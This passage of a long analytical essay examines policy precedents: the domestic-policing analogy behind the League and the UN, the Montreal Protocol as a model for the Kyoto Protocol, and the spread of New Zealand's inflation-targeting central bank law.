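| Voting | Unanimity on most matters | A majority, but each of the five permanent members has a veto on important decisions |
| Armed forces | Members could choose to contribute | Members were to agree in advance to make forces available |

The advance agreements on armed forces never came about. In April 1947 the committee of military chiefs reported that it could not agree on what the permanent members should contribute, and by August 1948 it had virtually stopped work. The veto also ruled out action against the five permanent members. The international lawyer James Brierly complained that the designers had discarded a scheme that might have worked and adopted one that could not work when world peace was really in danger.

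The UN Charter's system can work against a weaker state. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and later authorised the American-led war that drove Iraq out. But that war depended on governments volunteering their armies and on no permanent member using its veto.

The most important difference between policing a city and policing states was therefore how strength was distributed. A city's police are far stronger than any burglar and do not need him as an ally. Enforcement in Europe, however, depended on a few powers, and Italy was one of them. Britain and France had to weigh Abyssinia's fate against the risk of facing Germany without Italian help. According to Suganami, collective security would require, among other things, members that are willing to act against their short-term interests, have no special friendships or enmities,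 and are not too unequal in military power. He concludes that these conditions are virtually impossible to meet.

### Whether states are like people

Hedley Bull, one of the analogy's best-known critics, rejected the comparison between states and people. The comparison goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government would live in such fear and misery that they would submit to a common ruler. Bull gave four reasons why anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government, is easier for states to bear:

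- A person without a government has to spend so much effort on staying safe that little else is possible. States can be suspicious of each other and still give their citizens the conditions for industry and a civilised life, as Hobbes himself had noticed.
- States are free of many vulnerabilities that people have. For example, a single blow can kill a sleeping person, but it rarely destroys a state.
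- States are unequally vulnerable. In Hobbes's account even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so everybody has a reason to want a ruler. A great power has much less to fear from a small state.
- States are more self-sufficient. They can survive with little economic cooperation, and individuals generally can't.

Bull concluded that states can maintain a tolerable order through diplomacy, international law, cooperation among great powers, occasional war and the balance of power, in which states combine to stop any one of them from dominating. He also thought laws modelled on domestic ones could do harm by interfering with that balance. Abyssinia gives this objection some support, because the sanctions failed to save the country but helped push Italy towards Germany.

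Suganami replies that it is unclear for whom anarchy is supposed to be tolerable. Bull's first reason is about the lives of people, while the other three are about the "lives" of states, and a word like "vulnerable" means something different in each case. A state can survive a war that kills a tenth of its citizens, for example. Nuclear weapons have also weakened the claim about vulnerability, and dependence on trade has weakened the claim about self-sufficiency, though both points are still disputed. Fear of nuclear weapons prompted post-war plans for international control of atomic energy. The claim about inequality has held up best, and the UN's designers effectively conceded it when they gave the great powers a veto.

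E. H. Carr, a historian and former British diplomat, accepted that domestic politics held lessons for states but thought that the League's supporters had chosen the wrong ones. He argued that a government's hardest task is to deal with powerful groups, whose demands it can't suppress as easily as it can arrest a robber. So planners who want to prevent war should ask how some countries have avoided civil war, rather than how countries punish murderers.

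Carr drew his own precedent from relations between employers and trade unions. After long conflict, both sides in some countries had learned to accept conciliation and arbitration, although the unions kept the right to strike. Each side gave way when it was too weak to win or when the other's demand was reasonable. Carr thought that satisfied and dissatisfied states might learn to do the same, but that only experience could show whether they would.

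Leonard Woolf, a writer who had campaigned for the League, defended the original model. He argued that governments had 4,000 years of experience in regulating relations between groups as well as individuals. Preventing war between France and Germany might be harder than keeping the peace between two English counties, he said, but it was the same kind of problem. He thought the League had failed because its members were not committed enough to its principles. He argued that this failure no more disproved the League's approach than the failure of appeasement, which Carr had justified, disproved Carr's. Woolf suggested that in future states should have to defend only the victims of aggression in their own region.

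Woolf was right that the members lacked commitment, but that point supports much of the critics' case. Domestic policing was an attractive precedent partly because a city can make an arrest without depending on each resident's willingness to pay for it. A system that depends on its members in this way lacks that advantage.

The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht had a stronger case because he argued from particular legal rules. Domestic courts do not uphold a contract signed under duress, but international law traditionally upheld treaties that a victor had imposed by force. Lauterpacht saw this as a gap that could close as the law developed, and the written law has since largely closed it. The UN Charter bans aggressive war, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by unlawful force. Bordin's *The Analogy between States and International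 Organizations* describes how domestic law also shaped the international rules on territory and state responsibility for wrongdoing, although he agrees with those who now reject the idea that states are like individuals.

How much a ban on force achieves without police is still disputed. Some critics say the ban makes conflicts worse by convincing each side that it is legally in the right. Suganami finds no evidence for that and thinks the ban probably does some good, but it did not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

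### The American federation as a rehearsal for a world one

World federalists of the 1940s thought the League and the UN had copied too little of domestic government. Their favourite precedent was the American constitutional convention of 1787. The journalist Clarence Streit had proposed a federation of democracies on the American model in *Union Now* (1939), and in 1948 the historian Carl Van Doren called his account of the convention *The Great Rehearsal* because he saw the convention as a rehearsal for world federation.

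Before 1787 the American Congress could ask the thirteen states for money and soldiers but could not tax their citizens, and the states often failed to pay. The new constitution let a federal government tax and prosecute individuals directly, so it could usually enforce a law by arresting a person rather than fighting a state. The world federalists argued that the UN was as weak as the old Congress and needed the same remedy. This also seemed to answer Carr's objection, since a world government with such powers would deal with individuals.

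The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that people can't create a government by decreeing one, and that a government has only a limited ability to create the community it needs. The American constitution set out to form "a more perfect union", which implied that a union already existed. The colonists had formed it during their common war against Britain. A police force can control a minority that rejects the law, but only if most people already accept the government's authority. Wilson had made a similar point in 1917. He sympathised with the idea of a world federation, but said of the American constitution that "a most happy combination of historical conditions alone made that achievement possible."

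In Cartwright's terms, Niebuhr argued that a shared community is a support factor, which Americans could take for granted in 1787 but the world could not in 1949. Later American history supports him. When eleven southern states rejected federal authority in 1860 and 1861, the government could no longer enforce its laws there by arresting individuals and had to fight a civil war against the states' armies.

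The federalists replied that government also helps to create a community. There is some truth in this, since Americans' loyalty to the nation grew under the constitution. In Europe, six countries agreed in 1951 to give a common authority direct powers over their coal and steel companies, six years after a war in which some of them had been enemies. But they were neighbours with similar political systems, and they began with two industries. Their example supports gradual integration among willing states much better than it supports founding a world government at once. The lack of a common loyalty has so far been decisive against world government, and how far institutions could create such a loyalty is still disputed.

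The American federation is also a famous case that lasted, while several others failed. Gran Colombia, a union of territories in northern South America, broke up around 1830 after little more than a decade, although most of its leaders shared a language and had fought Spain together. The Federal Republic of Central America collapsed about ten years later, and the West Indies Federation lasted only from 1958 to 1962. A common language and a shared war of independence were evidently not enough to hold a federation together, so a world federation would need more than the conditions that Niebuhr found missing.

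## The ozone treaty as a model for the Kyoto Protocol

Most governments that set out to limit climate change in the 1990s had recently joined a treaty on another global problem caused by gases in the atmosphere. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, was working. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. Climate negotiators copied several parts of it into the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Kyoto achieved far less, and people still disagree about whether Montreal was the wrong model or Kyoto copied it badly.

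### How the Montreal Protocol works

The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and the cleaning of microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves firm limits to later protocols. Two years later in Montreal, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent and the European Community wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998 and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

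The negotiators expected to revise these limits. Richard Benedick, who negotiated for the United States, describes the process in *Contrasting Approaches* (1999). Independent experts regularly reassess the science, the technology and the costs, and the members then decide whether to go further. By the late 1990s they had extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90. In 1990 they agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, so a single government can't block the change.

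Poorer countries had ten more years before their limits began, and since 1990 a fund has paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Benedick reports that most of these countries moved faster than they had to. India used its ten years to build more CFC factories, hoping to supply the developing world after rich countries stopped. But its neighbours could already get the newer technology and closed their markets to CFCs, so India was left with factories it did not need.

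Article 4 of *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also requires members to restrict trade with countries that stay out. Without this rule, a CFC manufacturer could move to a non-member country and export from there. Each time another country joins, the remaining non-members lose customers, so the pressure to join grows.

Every UN member state has now joined the ozone treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent by the mid-2000s. The ozone layer heals slowly because some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) found that the 2025 ozone hole, the thinning that appears over Antarctica each year, was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its peak, the amount of missing ozone was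 more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. Weather also affects the hole, so a single year proves little. But WMO's head says that the layer has been recovering since 2000 and expects it to recover fully within decades, according to Wang's report for the news agency Xinhua, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026). WMO has also warned that the ability to track this recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

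American projections from the 1980s, which Sunstein reproduces, give a rough picture of what would have happened without the treaty. Without controls, the ozone layer would have thinned by about 16 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2100. With the treaty, the loss would be below 2 per cent at both dates. Some of that difference would have occurred anyway, because the United States and several other countries had begun to cut CFCs on their own. The treaty probably mattered most in Europe, where governments had wanted only a freeze, and in poorer countries, which would have had little reason to pay for substitutes.

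### What Kyoto borrowed and what it left out

Climate diplomacy followed the same sequence as the ozone treaties. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and added a protocol with numerical limits at Kyoto five years later. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level over the years 2008 to 2012. They could meet part of this target by buying unused allowances from each other or by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no limits.

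In *The Wrong Trousers*, Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner (2007) trace the Kyoto Protocol's design to three precedents. The ozone treaties supplied the sequence of a convention followed by a protocol, the targets with deadlines, and the idea of a scientific panel to advise negotiators. Emissions trading came from an American acid rain programme that let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. START, the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear warheads, suggested that rivals could make and verify matching cuts, which Kyoto would measure in tonnes of gas instead of warheads.

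The evidence of borrowing is strongest for the ozone treaties, because some of the people involved have described it. Benedick writes that he and others proposed the UN climate panel in 1987 and modelled it on an international assessment of ozone science. He also took part in a 1988 conference in Toronto that called for a 20 per cent cut in greenhouse gases by 2005. The participants had Montreal's recent success in mind, and Benedick admits that they made the number up. One per cent a year seemed reasonable, which gave 17 per cent by 2005, and they rounded it up to 20. Small island states and environmental groups then judged every other proposal against that figure.

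Emissions trading at Kyoto can be linked to the American acid-rain programme because American negotiators had experience of that programme and pressed for trading against European resistance. The case that START influenced Kyoto is weaker. Prins and Rayner rely mainly on the careers of people such as Vice-President Al Gore and his adviser Leon Fuerth, who had worked on arms control before climate. Those careers make an influence plausible, but Kyoto's negotiators could have taken the idea of targets with deadlines from the Montreal Protocol instead.

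Several parts of Montreal did not make it into Kyoto:

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| How long limits last | Permanently, unless members tighten them | One five-year period, with later periods left to new negotiations |
| Developing countries | Limits after ten years, with a fund to cover extra costs | No limits, but they can sell credits for cuts |
| Countries that stay out | Members restrict trade with them | No trade restrictions |

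The exemption for developing countries was deliberate. Joanna Depledge's official drafting history, *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (2000), records that governments decided in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate no new commitments for them. Neither the final articles nor the deleted drafts it lists include an article on trade with non-members. Negotiators later agreed that, as a penalty, members that missed their targets would have to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period. But a country could escape the penalty by leaving the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

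Benedick says that the Toronto conference took "precisely the wrong lesson from the ozone experience". Its participants remembered Montreal's targets but forgot that, about ten years earlier, the United States, Canada and a few other countries had banned CFCs in spray cans. Those bans encouraged manufacturers to find alternatives and soon cut emissions by about 30 per cent, although Benedick doubts that governments would have accepted a formal target of that size. By the time negotiators set targets in 1987, the industry had already begun to change.

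### Seven similarities

Sunstein lists seven ways in which ozone depletion and climate change are alike:

1. The public learned of both through fairly recent scientific work.
2. Both come from technologies in use in many countries and threaten harm on a large scale.
3. The gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so the harm is hard to reverse.
4. No country can solve either problem alone.
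5. Rich countries caused most of both, which gives poorer countries a claim to help or compensation.
6. Future generations face greater risks than the present one.
7. The United States is a crucial actor, because of its wealth and power and because it has emitted so much.

The seven similarities are true of both problems, so none can explain why the treaties fared so differently. A forecaster who judged the analogy by counting them would have been very optimistic about Kyoto. Some of them do bear on what a treaty has to do. For example, the long life of the gases is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show whether governments will think action is worth the cost. The seventh similarity shows that a great deal depended on the United States, but not whether it would support a treaty.

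### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein's explanation is that the American government expected to gain enormously from Montreal and to lose from Kyoto. He takes the figures for Montreal from a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars, and those for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars:

| Expected effect on the United States | Benefits | Costs | Net |
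|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, if all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, if the United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The benefits of the Montreal Protocol were so large because ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. The agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their CFCs. The costs were small because the United States had already given up most CFC spray cans and companies such as DuPont were making progress on substitutes, which they hoped to sell abroad.

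The second row of the table is the most important. Each dollar the United States spent on cutting CFCs would return about 65 dollars in benefits even if no other country acted, so CFCs did not pose a collaboration problem for it. But acting alone would mainly have delayed the damage, because growing emissions elsewhere would still have destroyed 49 per cent of the ozone layer by 2100. A treaty was therefore worth another 2.2 trillion dollars to the United States, which explains why it pressed other governments so hard.

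If the figures are right, the United States would have lost from Kyoto even with full compliance, so the treaty was not a collaboration problem for it either. Each dollar spent would have returned about four cents in benefits. Nordhaus and Boyer expected climate change to harm the United States less than most countries. They also expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because emissions from China, India and other developing countries would keep growing.

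This explanation also accounts for why Britain supported Kyoto after resisting limits on CFCs, which were a valuable export for its manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries. By 1997 British emissions had fallen because power stations were switching from coal to gas, and German emissions had fallen because East German industry had collapsed. Both countries could therefore promise cuts that they had already largely made for other reasons.

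Critics doubt that such calculations drove American climate policy. Daniel Magraw, a US official from 1992 to 2001, says in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008) that cost-benefit analysis did not play a strong role. He points instead to a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, the influence of the oil and coal industries, and the Senate's general reluctance to approve environmental treaties. His title comes from President George W. Bush's reported answer when one of Magraw's staff asked why he would not sign Kyoto. Magraw also notes that neither Clinton nor Bush submitted the treaty to the Senate, contrary to the common claim that the Senate rejected it.

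In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for the United States without setting any for developing countries. A unanimous vote is hard to attribute to partisanship, and the senators' stated reasons were close to Sunstein's. The evidence for Montreal is more direct. Benedick recalled that a study by the president's economic advisers, which found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, helped to settle a dispute within the Reagan administration. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of Kyoto's high costs and small benefits, not that they studied the figures. This limited claim holds up fairly well against Magraw's criticism.

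The figures themselves are much less secure. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argue that they give too little weight to the chance of catastrophic warming, which may be the main reason to cut emissions. Scott Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that the world's total benefits from Kyoto should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible, whereas Sunstein's sources imply a loss for the world of between 119 and 242 billion dollars. Orszag and Dinan also doubt Sunstein's proposal to bring in developing countries through global emissions trading. China would probably join only if it received generous allowances. The United States would then have fewer allowances and would have to buy more from China, which would make the treaty an even worse bargain for Americans by Sunstein's own measure.

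### Wrong model or incomplete copy

Prins and Rayner think the mistake was to use Montreal as a model at all. They distinguish "tame" problems, which may be complicated but have a clear end point, from "wicked" ones, which have no end point and which people cannot define without already having a solution in mind. A few companies in a handful of countries made CFCs and were confident of finding substitutes, whereas carbon dioxide comes from the fuels that power almost every economy. The other two precedents also dealt with tame problems. The acid-rain programme covered one gas from one industry under one legal system, so a company that broke its obligations could end up in court. START involved two governments and weapons that they owned.

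Prins and Rayner cite the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, as an example of what went wrong. Each government could give its own companies free permits, and together the governments handed out more than the companies needed. The price of a permit fell from over 30 euros a tonne to 20 cents.

Benedick and Barrett think the climate negotiators copied too little of what made Montreal work. In Benedick's view, they lacked steady leadership, realistic early steps and a serious effort to develop new technology. He points out that the largest industrialised countries cut their public spending on energy research by 35 per cent between 1985 and 1998, while promising to transform their energy use. Barrett puts more emphasis on enforcement. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he attributes Montreal's success to credible sanctions, well-designed compliance rules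 and a clear goal.

Accounts of the ozone treaty differ on whether it led companies to find substitutes for CFCs or was possible only because substitutes were already on the way. According to Benedick, nearly all uses of CFCs had no replacement when governments signed in 1987, and the treaty pushed companies to find them. If he is right, a similar treaty might do the same for clean energy. If the treaty depended on substitutes that were already coming, it is a poor guide to problems without them. There is some evidence for both views. American manufacturers seem to have dropped their opposition in 1986 after progress in the laboratory, but the electronics companies AT&T and Northern Telecom later found ways to clean microchips that were cheaper than CFCs, once they had a reason to look.

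The best way to separate the two diagnoses would be to apply the features of the Montreal Protocol that Kyoto lacked to carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A group of large economies would adopt permanent limits, restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and pay poorer members to switch to other energy sources. Benedick and Barrett would be right if the group's emissions then fell well below those of similar countries outside it, and Prins and Rayner would be right if emissions hardly changed. Nobody has run this test in full, though the European Union's charge on the carbon content of imported steel, cement and a few other goods is a small part of it.

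A third possible result is that governments would refuse to adopt the trade restrictions. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. Montreal's rules affected a short list of chemicals and products, but almost every traded good takes energy to make, so an equivalent rule for carbon would threaten most of world trade. If that is why negotiators left trade restrictions out of Kyoto, then Kyoto copied Montreal incompletely because the problem was different, and the two diagnoses are less distinct than they seem. Barrett proposes dividing the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

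### A first step that was not followed

Kyoto's defenders said that critics were judging it too early. In *The Seven Myths of Kyoto*, Michael Grubb and Joanna Depledge (2001) pointed out that Montreal's original 50 per cent cut was also far too weak to protect the ozone layer, and that governments later tightened it. Kyoto's first targets were likewise meant as an opening step by the countries best able to afford it, with stricter limits for more countries to follow. This was a fair reply to anyone who dismissed the treaty for its small first targets. It also implied that Kyoto would be strengthened as Montreal had been, a prediction that later events could test.

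Countries did better on the first Kyoto targets than Sunstein expected in 2007, when he thought it highly likely that most members of the European Union would miss theirs. That same year, the economist John Quiggin predicted in *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto* that the EU and Japan would narrowly succeed and that Canada would fail. Quiggin was right, and every industrialised country that stayed in the treaty met its obligations, some of them by buying credits. This compliance does not show that the treaty had a large effect, because the 2008 recession and the earlier collapse of Soviet industry caused much of the fall in emissions.

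Kyoto's limits did not tighten as Montreal's had. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the United States and Canada were outside the treaty. The amendment that set the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Montreal's members had tightened their limits because substitutes kept getting cheaper and nearly every country had already joined. Kyoto's defenders copied the plan to start small, but Kyoto lacked these conditions, which had made Montreal's later steps attractive.

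### Trade, Paris and Kigali

As the UN talks stalled, some people proposed GATT, the postwar trade regime, as a different precedent. It began in 1947 with 23 countries, which made a limited arrangement work and then expanded it. They suggested that a few large emitters could do the same for climate. Prins and Rayner likewise preferred talks among fewer than 20 countries. Quiggin replied that the number of countries had never been the obstacle, because the United States, Europe, China and India disagreed with each other and would still disagree in smaller talks.

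Michael Levi had used the GATT argument himself, but in *Another Reason that Changing Course on the Climate Diplomacy is so Hard* he draws on a history of trade institutions to add the objection that GATT was less new than it looks. It consisted of about a hundred bilateral deals, similar to those countries had made in the 1930s, and it aimed to recover earlier gains from trade. Governments cooperate more easily with familiar tools, and they had no earlier climate regime to restore. GATT's members could also deny outsiders many of their tariff cuts, whereas everyone benefits from a cooler climate whether or not they join. Levi suggests starting with smaller changes to existing arrangements.

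The Paris Agreement of 2015 included almost every country, but it did so by giving up negotiated national targets, the feature that Kyoto had most visibly taken from Montreal. Each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and is expected to submit a stronger pledge every five years, with no penalty for missing it. This avoids the fight over how much each country must cut, but governments are still tempted to leave the cuts to others. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

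In November 2025, the UN projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under the policies then in force, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. That is still far above the agreement's goal of well below 2°C. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in the same decade, partly because of national policies that began before 2015, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the agreement caused.

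The Montreal Protocol has also become a climate treaty. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and Prins and Rayner cite an estimate that phasing them out may have slowed warming more than full compliance with Kyoto would have. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but, as Wang notes, can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016 Montreal's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to reduce HFCs gradually. It has the features that Kyoto lacked, including limits for developing countries, money from the existing fund and, from 2033, restrictions on trade with countries that have not accepted it. China and India joined in 2021. The US Senate, which had been hostile to Kyoto, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American companies that make HFC substitutes.

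The Kigali Amendment's effect on the climate will take years to measure, because many developing countries had to freeze their HFCs only in 2024 and others have until 2028. But its acceptance already counts against the strongest form of Prins and Rayner's argument, since governments have agreed to binding limits on a greenhouse gas through a treaty structured like the Montreal Protocol. It doesn't show which diagnosis is right for carbon dioxide. HFCs, like CFCs, come from a small industry that already had substitutes, so Prins and Rayner could have predicted the result as easily as Benedick and Barrett.

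## Central banks and legal codes copied from country to country

The Kyoto Protocol was a single copy of the Montreal Protocol, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the copying was at fault. Other institutions have been copied many times, so researchers can count how often the copies worked and look for what the successful ones had in common. Dozens of countries have adopted New Zealand's approach to central banking, and most of the world took its civil and commercial law from a few European countries.

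### New Zealand's central bank law

From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, prices in New Zealand typically rose by 10 to 15 per cent a year. A central bank can slow inflation by raising interest rates, which discourages spending, but output and employment usually fall for a while. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams 2018) describes how successive governments tightened policy and then loosened it when these effects appeared. The law required the Reserve Bank to carry out the government's monetary policy, so the bank could not keep policy tight on its own.

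Economists had a theory of why promises of low inflation fail. A government can make the promise sincerely and still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Firms and unions expect this, so they set high prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without a lasting gain in jobs. If people believe that an independent bank will keep prices stable, they settle for smaller price and wage increases, and low inflation is easier to achieve.

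The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 gave the bank one objective, stable prices, in place of a list that had included production, trade and full employment. The finance minister and the governor had to agree and publish an inflation target, initially 0 to 2 per cent. The bank then set interest rates itself and had to explain its decisions in public. The governor alone was responsible for those decisions and could be dismissed for "inadequate performance". Economists call this use of a public target to guide interest rates "inflation targeting".

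The officials had thought hard about independence and accountability, but less about what the inflation target should be. "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck," Roger Douglas, then finance minister, told The Japan Times (2023). Inflation was within the target range by 1991. Canada adopted a target that year, Britain in 1992, and Australia and Sweden in 1993. *Macro Effects of Formal Adoption of Inflation Targeting* (Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani, 2023) lists 33 adopters by 2016, including Brazil, Ghana and India.

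The copies were not exact. *Legislating for independence*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, notes that British reformers studied the 1989 Act closely but passed a less radical law in 1998. New Zealand has also changed its own model. By 2018 ministers and governors had signed 13 target agreements, and the government was planning to add an employment objective and replace the single decision-maker with a committee, as in Australia and the United States.

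McDermott and Williams also point to conditions outside the Act. By March 1985 New Zealand had floated its currency, and the government had committed to covering its deficits by borrowing from the public. In Cartwright's terms, these were support factors. A central bank that has to defend a fixed exchange rate or print money for the treasury can't also set interest rates to meet an inflation target, even if the law requires it to.

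### Independence and low inflation

The case for copying central bank independence rested largely on a simple comparison of 16 rich countries. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. It found little sign that political control affected growth or employment, so independence seemed to offer lower inflation without harming either.

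Voters' fear of inflation could also explain the correlation. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Such voters will support an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. A country that copies the bank but lacks such voters may gain much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the related criticism that these studies had found only the proximate cause of low inflation. It adds that researchers had to turn legal provisions into numerical scores, and that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Under a fixed rate, a country's inflation depends heavily on the currency to which its own is tied.

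Central bank independence did not protect countries in 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine drove up energy and food prices. In *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge*, Imam and Poghosyan (2025) measured each country's inflation against its own average. By the end of that year, inflation had risen about 2.2 percentage points more in countries whose laws gave the central bank above-average independence. The gap had closed by late 2023. Imam and Poghosyan suggest that the more independent banks may have trusted their reputations and waited too long to act. One shock is weak evidence about the long run, and these banks had delivered lower inflation from 2019 until the invasion. Still, the episode is evidence that independence does not protect against every kind of inflation.

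### Regression to the mean

Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, tested inflation targets themselves. They compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average yearly inflation, in per cent, was as follows:

| | From 1985 until targeting began | Afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries with targets | 5.84 | 1.88 | 3.96 |
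| Thirteen countries without | 3.72 | 1.95 | 1.77 |
| New Zealand (target) | 10.23 | 1.94 | 8.29 |
| Portugal (no target) | 10.64 | 3.54 | 7.10 |
| United Kingdom (target) | 5.50 | 2.43 | 3.07 |
| Italy (no target) | 5.72 | 3.29 | 2.43 |

For the countries without targets, the dividing date is the average date on which the other countries began targeting. Inflation fell by 2.19 percentage points more in the countries with targets, but the targets may not explain the whole difference. Those countries also started with higher inflation, and unusually high inflation tends to come down anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to temporary causes, so the next result is likely to be less extreme.

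Suppose six countries have an underlying inflation rate of 5 per cent. Bad harvests and other temporary shocks raise actual inflation to 7 per cent in three of them, while good luck lowers it to 3 per cent in the other three. Two of the countries at 7 per cent adopt an inflation target that has no effect. Over the next few years the shocks pass, cheaper imports reduce the underlying rate everywhere, and all six countries end up at 2 per cent.

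Inflation has fallen by 5 points in the two countries with targets and by an average of 2 points in the other four (5, 1, 1 and 1). The target therefore appears to have cut inflation by 3 points, even though it had no effect. The error comes from comparing countries that started with different inflation rates. Three countries began at 7 per cent, and inflation fell by 5 points in all three, including the one without a target.

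Ball and Sheridan made the fair comparison by adding each country's initial inflation to the calculation. Their estimate was:

change in inflation = 1.12 − 0.55 × *D* − 0.78 × initial inflation

Here *D* is 1 for a country with a target and 0 for one without. The countries with targets had started 2.12 points higher, which accounts for about 1.65 (0.78 × 2.12) of the 2.19 points and leaves about 0.55 for the target. An estimate that far from zero could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.14). Ball and Sheridan also found no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, for growth or for interest rates. They found no harm either, and said they were not arguing against targets.

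The study mostly compares inflation targets with other serious ways of controlling inflation. Eight of the thirteen countries without targets later joined the euro, and in the 1990s they were fixing their exchange rates and meeting the entry conditions, which included low inflation. Germany and Switzerland targeted growth in the money supply. Leaving out the euro countries did not change the results much, but it left only five countries with targets and five without. A country with no working strategy might gain more from a target than these averages suggest.

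### The replies and the evidence from poorer countries

Petra Geraats, a Cambridge economist, objects that such tests are too weak "to distinguish an oasis from a mirage". Ball and Sheridan's own figures give this some support. Their estimate of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.35, so it is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 1.3 points, which would be valuable, to a harm of about 0.2. The result is also sensitive to the data. Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test for the same countries and period with yearly instead of quarterly figures, and found a statistically significant benefit of 1.14 points.

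Timing is another difficulty. Dubey and Mishra (2023), in *Anticipation of central banks' adoption of inflation targeting*, observe that most central banks had brought inflation down a long way before they adopted targets. If firms and unions changed their behaviour because they saw the target coming, a comparison that starts on the official date misses part of the effect, as may have happened with the Helsinki Protocol. But governments may also have waited until inflation had mostly fallen before adopting a target, in which case the target did little to cause the earlier fall.

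Data from more years and countries have mostly supported Ball and Sheridan. Bhalla and colleagues extended the data for rich countries to 2019 and found that the estimated benefit shrank from about 1 point to zero once they allowed for initial inflation. They then ran the same test on 101 emerging and developing economies, leaving out those with very high inflation. There, the same adjustment reduced the apparent benefit from 4.75 points to a statistically insignificant 0.78.

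They also compared 23 adopters one by one with artificial twins, the method that Isaksen used for pollution treaties. Eight had lower inflation than their twins in the five years after adoption, and the difference was statistically significant in three: Colombia, Mexico and Poland. In a later column, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, they counted six significant reductions. Roberto Duncan, Enrique Martínez-García and Patricia Toledo used the same method in *Just Do IT?* and found somewhat more positive results. Inflation fell significantly relative to the twins in about a third of countries, with larger gains in poorer ones. Nearly half became substantially better at keeping inflation near the target.

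In 1997 some economists at the International Monetary Fund doubted that developing countries met the conditions for inflation targeting. The results for Colombia, Mexico and Poland suggest that they were too pessimistic about middle-income countries with a history of high inflation. The results were less encouraging in Ghana, where inflation averaged 12.9 per cent in the three years before the country adopted a target in 2007 and 15.5 per cent in the three years after.

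Countries with inflation targets did no better than those without when inflation surged in 2022. Imam and Poghosyan compared 33 countries with targets and 37 without. Inflation peaked at around 9 per cent in both groups, and in 2023 it fell faster in the countries without targets, although the central banks with targets had raised interest rates by more. Interest rates can't increase the supply of gas or grain, so the surge was a hard test for any monetary policy. It is weaker evidence about inflation caused by too much spending, which was New Zealand's problem in the 1980s.

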